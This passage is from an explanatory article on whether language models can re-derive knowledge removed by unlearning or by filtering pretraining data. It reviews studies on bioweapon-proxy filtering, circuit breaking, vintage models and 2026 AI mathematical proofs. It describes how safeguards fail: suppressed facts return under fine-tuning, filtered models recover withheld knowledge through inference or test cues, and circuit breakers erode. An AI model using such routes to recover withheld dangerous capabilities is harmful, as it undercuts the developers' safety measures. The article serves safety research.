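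A developer who can find the routes can also try to cut them cheaply. Wang, Niu and colleagues' method first asks the model for facts connected to the target, and reads its internal states for related names that its answers leave out. A second model discards chains that do not support the target. The method then chooses the set of facts C that breaks every remaining chain at the lowest total cost:

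$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

Here c(t) is the model's confidence in fact t, so the method tends to remove facts with low confidence. In the Weasley example, it would remove Ginny's links instead of Ron's if hers had lower confidence.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on 100 Harry Potter facts per model, combining it with five unlearning methods. These are the results for one of the five:

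| Model | Facts deleted | Score for weakening the routes | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.883 | 89% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 93% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 84% |

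Deleting only the facts in a minimum cut clearly does less damage than deleting everything connected to the target. But the score is an average over routes, and one open route is enough to derive the target fact. The Harry Potter facts stored in Qwen contained 3,197 routes, or about 32 per target. If unlearning either cut a route completely or left it whole, a score of 0.883 would leave nearly four of the 32 open on average.

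The method also gets worse as the list of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score over the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the routes to the added targets. A list of dangerous facts could easily have more than 200 entries.

### Whether the model makes the deduction itself

In all these tests, a set of rules or a second model combined the remaining facts. The tests show that a deleted fact can be derived from what the unlearned model retains, so a person could recover it by asking the right questions and putting the answers together. They do not show that the model would produce the fact if asked for it directly.

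Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether a model could itself reinvent an algorithm it had unlearned. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn, one at a time, 20 classic algorithms such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then set programming problems that a model could solve within the time limit only by using the missing algorithm or something equally fast. The model had 128 attempts for each algorithm, could run its code, and received feedback on failed attempts.

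Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. The models recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, in 83% to 98% of attempts, but they never recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rates as easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model, while no model recovered any of the six hardest.

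Written reasoning again made a large difference. The version of Qwen3 4B trained to reason at length succeeded in 30% of attempts on average, compared with 7% for the version without that training.

The unlearning may have been incomplete, so some of these algorithms may have been remembered rather than derived. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as a rough upper limit on what the models could reinvent. They found that recovery dropped by 19% to 39% when they only prevented a model from writing the algorithm's name, without changing its weights, so the original models had relied heavily on recall.

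Given step-by-step hints, both reasoning models solved at least one problem for every algorithm. This suggests that unlearning had not ruined their ability to write the programs, and that they failed without the hints because they lacked the idea. But these are small models, and the strongest models of 2026 would probably rediscover more of the algorithms.

### Facts that were only suppressed

Several studies delete a fact and then ask questions that depend on it. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned who runs Tesla but can still say where Tesla's chief executive was born. Here the deleted fact is a premise, whereas in the Weasley example it is the conclusion. If the premise were really gone, the model could not deduce the birthplace from the remaining facts, so a right answer means that the model either still has the premise or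 has a shortcut that links Tesla directly to the birthplace.

Choi and colleagues measured how often a model ranked the right answer first. After unlearning with one common method, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99% to 67% on the deleted facts themselves, but only from 98% to 90% on questions of two to four hops that needed them. If it had been combining only the facts it could still give directly, it should have scored about 67% at most on those questions. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 89% to 37% on the deleted facts but rose from 81% to 89% on the questions that depended on them. Better deduction is a poor explanation for that rise, and the unlearning had probably trained the models to avoid an answer when the question took a particular form.

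In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the measured effect of unlearning depends heavily on the form of the question. They tested models after unlearning with six logical types of question, including chains, questions that require ruling out alternatives, and questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. One method removed 72% of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on direct questions but only 31% when the model had to rule out alternatives. On Qwen3 32B, the figures were 59% and 16%. Elimination questions supply candidate answers, which also helped models with reversed facts. Another method showed the opposite pattern on Llama, removing 22% of its accuracy on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions, so no single type of question is a reliable check.

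Facts that nothing else implies provide the cleanest test for suppression. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) asked, for example, whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Removing a fact fully means that the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, if the true answer had been different. Deeb and Roger tested facts that don't imply one another, so any that returned must have survived in the weights. For facts learned in pretraining, most of the accuracy came back under every unlearning method that left the model otherwise useful. Facts taught by fine-tuning seemed easier to remove, so the 2024 experiments on invented families may overstate how well unlearning works.

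The condition is less useful for implied facts, because the premises carry the same information as the conclusion, as they did for Mara's supervisor.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, found that a reasoning model could stop giving removed information in its final answers while its written reasoning still contained some of it. Later work such as *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as preventing the information from being either revealed or indirectly reconstructed in the reasoning. The 2025 finding does not show whether the model recalled the information or worked it out while reasoning.

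### Facts that were never in the training data

Unlearning is usually meant to imitate withholding. The standard in *DUSK* (2025) is a model trained only on the documents that the developer wants to keep, so an unlearned model should retain any knowledge that those documents share with the deleted ones. By this standard, a model that has unlearned the sibling fact should still be able to name Ron's and Ginny's parents. Deep unlearning therefore requires removing more knowledge than withholding the target sentence would remove.

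The results about derivation on paper carry over fully, because they depend only on which premises remain. Filtering out only the conclusion is equivalent to superficial unlearning, and the Weasley count roughly indicates how many more facts a developer would have to remove when facts are closely linked.

Unlearning may only suppress a fact, leaving a trace that can be brought back. A model that never saw the fact has no such trace if the facts it did see don't imply it, so unlearning's poor record is no reason to expect withholding to fail in the same way. Both methods also damage knowledge of unrelated facts, unlearning by disturbing weights that store many facts at once, and filtering by removing whatever else was in the deleted documents.

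It is harder to say how far the tests of a model's own deductions apply to models that never saw the fact. An unlearned model was once trained on the fact, and that training may have left links that make the fact easier to deduce. But unlearning can also impair the model's reasoning, which makes the fact harder to deduce. Training a new model without the fact would remove both problems, but Zhao and colleagues judged this too expensive for their 20 algorithms.

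The search for routes may still help a developer who plans to withhold a fact. The developer can use an existing model that has learned the fact to find other facts that lead to it, then filter out the set that is easiest to remove and blocks those routes before training the next model. The search would miss some routes, as it did for the Harry Potter facts, and each fact to be filtered may appear in thousands of documents.

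## Models trained on filtered data

Unlearning experiments start with a model that was already trained on the missing fact. Training a model from scratch without the fact is a cleaner test, and a few groups have trained models this way. They withheld whole subjects rather than lists of facts, so their filters removed many premises along with the conclusions. The filters left in neighbouring sciences, which may imply some of what is missing. None of the groups set out to measure inference, so any evidence about it comes from comparing their scores across different tests and filters.

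### Withholding a branch of biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They withheld biology topics that stand in for knowledge about biological threats. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on these topics, and the strict filter dropped every document that contained two or more of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase with more scientific text. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%.

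On a set of labelled documents, the list of terms flagged 98% of those about the withheld topics, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about them. The list included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics". This imprecision may help with withholding, because the filter also removes some of the facts that imply the withheld ones.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Mild filter |
|---|---|---|---|
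| Withheld biology, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Withheld biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filters therefore removed much of the withheld knowledge, with almost no loss of other knowledge.

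### Guessing and elimination

The biology scores come from a shortened version of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, because models could guess many of the answers in the original. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original's 1,273 questions, and three other models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three got right and kept the other 868. The strictly filtered model scored 49% on the dropped questions, so including them would have made it look far more knowledgeable than it was.

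In another version of the test, the model never sees the options together. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, given the question, and the most probable answer counts as its choice. The strictly filtered model did no better than chance on this version.

With the answer options shown, the filtered model scored 35.4%. Random guessing on 868 questions would rarely stray more than 3 points from 25%, so this margin is too large to be luck. A model that could rule out one wrong option on each question and guess among the other three would score 33.3%, slightly less than the filtered model.

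Hiding the options reduced the unfiltered model's margin over chance from 18.0 points to 11.3, or 63% of the original. The filtered model scored 24.4% with the options hidden. If its 10.4-point margin with the options shown had come from the same sort of knowledge, it should have kept about 6.5 points and scored 31.5%. The comparison is rough, since the tests with and without options use somewhat different questions. But the result is consistent with a model that can recall almost none of the withheld facts and either uses general biology to reject implausible options or picks up on how the options are worded.

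Using general biology to rule out options would be a weak form of inference that helps only someone who can already list the likely answers. Documents that slipped past the filter are a less likely explanation, because a model that had read the answers in them should have recalled some with the options hidden. The multiple-choice score also did not fall when the researchers removed nearly twice as many documents from the final phase.

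In a failed experiment from the same project, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the withheld topics with false content, hoping that models trained on them would learn falsehoods in place of the missing facts. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit cues in the test. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, especially in a version that Claude had altered only subtly.

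### How long the ignorance lasted

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the researchers trained the filtered models further on papers about the withheld topics. After 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, the models still scored well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much further training. Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' earlier training data, and the researchers expect that collecting good papers would be a bigger obstacle than the computing. The papers supply the facts directly, so a model that recovers in this way has not inferred them.

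Further training on unrelated text reveals more about what was in the weights. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes unwanted topics. After training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking had evidently left the knowledge in the weights, as unlearning often does, while the filtered models had no such hidden knowledge.

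### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can use the withheld knowledge when it is in the prompt. In one test, Claude wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstracts.

The filters had therefore left the models' ability to read and apply biology intact, and a search engine could supply any of the withheld material that is public. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, so the researchers recommend combining the two, though no combination they tried held up in every test. They add that a company with private weights could benefit from this weakness by connecting the model to a database of the withheld material for trusted users only.

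In 2025 they added that a model with a search tool would probably give little extra help, since people can search for themselves. This argument is less convincing for the agents of 2026, which can find, read and compare many papers without supervision.

The abstracts stated the answers outright, so this test did not require inference either. Nobody seems to have checked whether a filtered model can infer a withheld fact from passages that only imply it. It probably can when the inference is short, because even small models reverse and combine facts easily when the premises are in the prompt.

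### A one-third cut at Anthropic

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, withheld text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about the withheld subjects, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. That looks like a small effect, but chance is 25%, so the share of the margin above chance that survived was

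$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

Filtering removed a third of the margin. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the true reduction is probably between 28% and 39%. General knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

The same numbers also show how little these models knew in the first place. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

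$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this measure, the unfiltered model knew about 11.6% of the answers and the filtered model knew 7.7%. The result may not hold for a model that knows most of the answers.

Two-thirds of the margin remained, and documents that the filter missed could account for much of it. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on examples written by a language model. The classifier that did best on those examples did badly on real text. When they added it as a second check to the filter they eventually chose, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the one trained without filtering. Even small amounts of stray text can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from occasional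 French phrases in those documents.

Inference is another possible source of the margin. The filter deliberately kept general chemistry and biology, which must imply some of the withheld answers or at least make some of the wrong options less likely. The kept and withheld texts are also closely related, since natural science suffered most when a filter was too aggressive. Some of the margin may also come from guessing. The questions came from the same collection as the biology test that the *Deep Ignorance* researchers had to rebuild, and Chen and colleagues do not describe removing the guessable ones.

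Comparing a single pair of models cannot show how much of the remaining knowledge comes from documents the filter missed and how much the model infers from premises left in the data. Chen and colleagues varied the filter's strictness, which could in principle separate the two, since the contribution from missed documents should shrink as the filter catches more of them. But a stricter filter also starts to remove premises, so both contributions shrink.

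### Filtering single tokens

When a harmless article contains a dangerous sentence, a filter that drops whole documents must either let the sentence through or lose the article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a filter that works on individual tokens. Its models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so the paper used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. One version of the filter replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker. Another left them in the input but did not train the model to predict them.

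The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and compared them by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about one-thirtieth as much computing as the filtered model when the researchers had dropped whole documents, and less than one seven-thousandth as much when they had hidden single tokens.

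This slowdown grew with scale because the filtered models improved more slowly at medicine as they got bigger. If an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls with computing C as A·C^(−α), and a filtered model's falls as B·C^(−β) with a smaller exponent β, then the slowdown is

$$S = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing would make the slowdown ten times as large.

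The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in this range, though it would be expected to narrow if larger models could work out medicine from the biology they had kept. The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On ordinary health questions answered in their own words, the model trained with filtered tokens was correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another fluently explained that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

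A linear classifier using the filtered models' internal states could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as with the unfiltered model, but it did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models apparently represented medicine as a separate subject, but not its internal structure.

Models seem to have learned something from medical tokens that they received as input but weren't trained to predict. When the researchers retrained the models on medical articles, those that had never seen the medical tokens needed about four times as much text to catch up with the unfiltered model as those that had received them as input. This is probably because the second group had to learn something about the medical words to predict the text around them, much as models can infer a hidden fact from scattered evidence. A developer who wants to withhold a subject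 should therefore remove the text from the model's input as well as exclude it from the loss.

All these models are far smaller than the ones that can join well-known facts directly, and the trend might reverse in larger models. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more in its prompt, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Missed examples are hard to avoid. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective.

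Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an alternative to filtering that tolerates mislabelled documents. They reserve a small part of the model's weights for the unwanted subject, let documents labelled as unwanted change only those weights, and set them to zero after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject also tend to change mostly the reserved weights, so this step also removes much of what the model learned from documents the filter missed. On a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it used 6% more computing.

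Knowledge localisation, as they call it, sets weights to zero but leaves premises elsewhere, so the removed knowledge may still be inferred, as it may be after filtering. Neighbouring subjects may have supplied few of these premises, at least to a model this small. In one of their comparisons, a model trained without biology needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. It needed only slightly more, 92 million, when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

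Filtering also has limits in models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that filtering the pretraining data of protein language models was moderately effective, but its effect did not last under further training (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*).

### Whether a capable model could re-derive the rest

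Researchers disagree about whether a much more capable model could work out the withheld knowledge from first principles. Some think it could, because people invented every existing technology once without instructions, and a model that knows general science and reasons well should be able to do so again. They argue that a developer could prevent this only by crippling the model, because it would use the same abilities that make it useful. Others accept that general knowledge may imply the rest in principle, but argue that if a whole pattern is missing from what a model has learned to write, inventing it through written reasoning is disproportionately harder in practice than recalling or adapting something familiar.

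The appeal to human inventors is weaker than it looks, because inventors also ran experiments, and many experimental results can't be deduced from the data a filter would leave in place. A model could calculate a child's dose from the adult dose and some physiology, but it could not deduce which of two similar drugs did better in a trial it never read about. The developer can therefore rely on the data processing inequality to keep facts like the trial result out of reach, however capable the model is, but not facts like the child's dose.

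How quickly a model can re-derive withheld knowledge also depends heavily on how soon it finds out that it has made a mistake. Suppose a procedure involves ten choices, and each attempt at a choice has an independent 50% chance of being right. If the model can check each choice as it goes, it needs about 20 attempts at single choices. If it learns only at the end whether all ten were right, it needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts at the whole procedure. Re-derivation should therefore come much sooner in mathematics and programming, where a model can test its own work, than in laboratory science.

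The experiments on unlearned algorithms fit both sides of the dispute. Small models reinvented most of the simpler algorithms but none of the hardest, even though they could run and correct their code. This suggests that models can re-derive a missing idea, but that doing so quickly gets harder the further the idea is from what they know.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives a reason to use both filtering and monitoring. A model that has to reason at length about a subject it never learned will write much more than a model that remembers it, which gives a monitor more to detect. This responds to a separate objection, that filtering is pointless even if re-derivation is hard. On that view, a model with search tools can look up whatever the filter removed, so the developer must monitor its use anyway, and good monitoring would make the filter unnecessary. The paper's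 argument works only when the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor.

### Filtered models and extended reasoning

No published study appears to have taken a model trained from scratch on filtered data, let it reason at length, and measured how much of the withheld knowledge it recovered. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained as chatbots and answered each question immediately. The medical models had some chatbot training, but at 1.8 billion parameters they could hardly have reasoned their way to a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues leave recovery through prompting to future work.

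Such a study would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same training in reasoning, with no search tool, and sort the questions in advance by whether the text left after filtering implies the answer. If reasoning raised the filtered model's scores only on questions with implied answers, that would be good evidence that it had inferred those answers. Anyone can download the *Deep Ignorance* models for this, but even the unfiltered one gets 45% on MMLU, so they are poor candidates for long reasoning.

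The nearest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model that performs long tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed computer security data from the training of this model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, while keeping general programming skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The failure rate doubled, but the model still succeeded at most of the tasks and did better than its predecessor.

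We would expect this result if skill at finding flaws came largely from skill at programming, where a model can check its own work. But we cannot tell from the comparison whether the model re-derived anything. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with further training, and K3 may have read the removed material during pretraining. If so, part of the 81.0% is memory. Models trained only on text from before a certain date avoid this problem, because the later knowledge did not exist when that text was written.

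## Results that no training text contained

A model trained only on old text can be right about later inventions, wars or discoveries only through inference or luck, unless newer text got into its training data. So far, such models have worked out very little about what came next. New mathematics provides a comparable test for much stronger models, because no training document can contain a proof that nobody had found. The leading models of 2026 have proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

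### Models trained on old text

In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposes using models trained only on text from before a chosen date to test how well language models can forecast and invent. Researchers could give a model whose training text ends in 2019 the first reports of the pandemic and compare its forecasts with what happened. They could also test whether a model whose text ends in 1989 can reinvent the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. Researchers already know that these ideas are good, so they would not have to judge a new proposal on its merits, which is hard. Evans also suggests easier versions of this test, such as giving a model hints towards special relativity.

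The main obstacle is a lack of data. Evans says a model might need 50 trillion words, far more than anyone has from earlier centuries. He proposes having a model paraphrase the old documents to produce more text. That model should also be trained only on old text, since a modern one could add later knowledge.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a modern twin on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each model took about

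$$6 \times (13 \times 10^{9}) \times (260 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 15 times as many.

To test Talkie on later events, researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte of text. The figure rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Even an extra 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-byte description 2²⁰, or about a million, times less probable. But the measure depends on the wording of a description as well as the event. A model that assigned a high probability to space travel would still assign a low one to the word "Sputnik", so the curve is weak evidence of how much Talkie could infer.

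Programming is a clearer test, since Python did not exist until 1991. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few example programs and then set them problems from a standard test, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder:

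$$\text{encode: } x \mapsto (x + 5) \bmod 26, \qquad \text{decode: } x \mapsto (x - 5) \bmod 26$$

Talkie copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but the prompt had supplied the programming language and the rest of the program.

Talkie also scored below its modern twin on standard tests, particularly tests of knowledge. About half of the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930. If Talkie could derive much of the later knowledge from what it had read, it should have done better on those questions. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the mix of subjects in old books and from bad transcription. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human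 transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

### Later text that leaked in

Some of Talkie's knowledge of the years after 1930 comes from later text that leaked into its training data, not from inference. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still contained information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The larger version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text gets in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a new edition adds an introduction or footnotes. The training that turned Talkie into a chatbot may have added a little more of this knowledge, because Claude models graded its answers and took part in its practice conversations.

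A leak looks just like a successful prediction, so researchers have to rule out leaks before they credit a model with inference. A model also does not always produce a leaked fact when asked about it. In a conversation quoted in The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's answer was that a second world war was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It correctly identified China and Japan as a possible flashpoint, but it could have learned that from newspapers of the 1920s. It also predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so Talkie was probably repeating an older prediction rather than extrapolating from the latest text it had.

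In *GPT-1905*, the developer mhla describes a smaller model with 3.29 billion parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens from English books and newspapers. It follows GPT-1900 and moves the cutoff to just before Einstein published special relativity. The training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work, but not relativity or the photon. This makes it well suited to a test in physics, because Lorentz had already published much of the mathematics that special relativity uses. But the model is a poor candidate for finding the theory, because its training took about 4% as much computation as Talkie's and it can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages, which leaves little room for long reasoning.

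Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues would like to use vintage models to study such questions, but they report no results on scientific discovery.

### The proofs of 2026

A theorem, like the strength of a chess opening, follows from rules that any large training set contains. The data processing inequality therefore does not rule out a model deriving the theorem, however hard the proof is to find.

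In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as a form of raw research data, which experts still have to turn into understanding.

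On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the entries of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, both are sums of n! products, but the minus signs in the determinant make a shortcut possible. With n = 20, the shortcut takes on the order of 20³ = 8,000 steps, while the full sum has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that any such calculation needs at least this many operations, for some constant c:

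$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power of n is enough. But it grows very slowly. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the exponent reaches 3 only when n is about 134 million. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so the proof leaves most of the permanent's apparent difficulty unexplained.

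The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to the claim that, for large x, the number of primes up to x differs from a known smooth estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

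These conjectures were famous and most experts believed them, so a model could have reproduced that belief without deriving anything. Only the proofs were missing from its training data. The conjectures are therefore an imperfect stand-in for a withheld fact, where the conclusion itself is missing.

Two other results from the same months are closer. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case, and many theorists relied on it as a working assumption. OpenAI and Anthropic have both refuted it. Guessing from the tone of the literature would have given the wrong answer, so the right one had to come from a derivation. Aaronson also describes a new method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network without using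 randomness, which theorists had sought for decades. The three computer scientists who published it credit its main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. A working method resembles dangerous know-how more than a yes-or-no theorem does. Unlike the small models that reinvented algorithms after unlearning them, Astra could not have drawn on a trace of the method left in its weights.

### The work behind the proofs

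The Riemann proof followed a partial success that Anthropic reported in August. An unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, and Claude raised the proven minimum share that do from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, describes a campaign of sixty launches and focuses on two research runs within it.

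The full proof needed more human help. In the statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he was working on a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting. He then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, and from there Claude went far beyond him. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used on a version of the hypothesis for other number systems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the proof seems to have required the expertise of its human guide, unlike other recent AI results. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to the coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

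Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. If the proof built on that announcement, it used information that was probably too recent to be in Claude's training data. The proof is strong evidence that a model can derive a distant conclusion, but this possibility makes it weaker evidence that a model can do so from its training data alone.

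Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later called his first figure of more than 250,000 pages a joke. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is much shorter, at 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. An internal research model found the result and wrote the paper, and Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

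Aaronson's first impression was that Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP use similar techniques. Both include a difficult compression step and end with diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods in the field. The release of similar proofs by two companies on the same day suggests that the literature already contained most of what a strong enough model needed.

### Why mathematics went so much further

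Talkie is tiny by the standards of 2026, with less than half a percent as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it learned from far less text. Levine and colleagues turned it into a chatbot with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then trained it to follow instructions, but it had no training in long reasoning. That alone could matter a great deal, because in the experiments on unlearned algorithms, a small model trained to reason at length succeeded about four times as often as the version without that training.

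Automatic checking also favours mathematics. Suppose each attempt at a proof has an independent probability p of being right. With a reliable checker, the chance that N attempts yield at least one proof known to be right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If p, the chance that a single attempt gives a correct proof, is 1%, then 500 attempts will include at least one correct proof more than 99% of the time. A checker can identify it, but someone without a checker who picks one of the 500 at random has only a 1% chance of picking a correct one. A developer can also use the checker to reward correct proofs in training, which raises p.

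The checker has to be very strict, because nobody can read millions of lines of code. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to accept or reject each proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, although Breitner has not seen an agent try to exploit one unprompted. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

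Checking is not enough without a capable model. Talkie's programming test also allowed 100 attempts with automatic marking, but Talkie still produced only one-line programs and small edits. A fairer comparison would train a large reasoning model only on old text and ask it for later theorems. That would remove the differences in size and training method, leaving only the difference in training text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT but probably not for one like those that wrote the 2026 proofs.

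### Facts that need an observation

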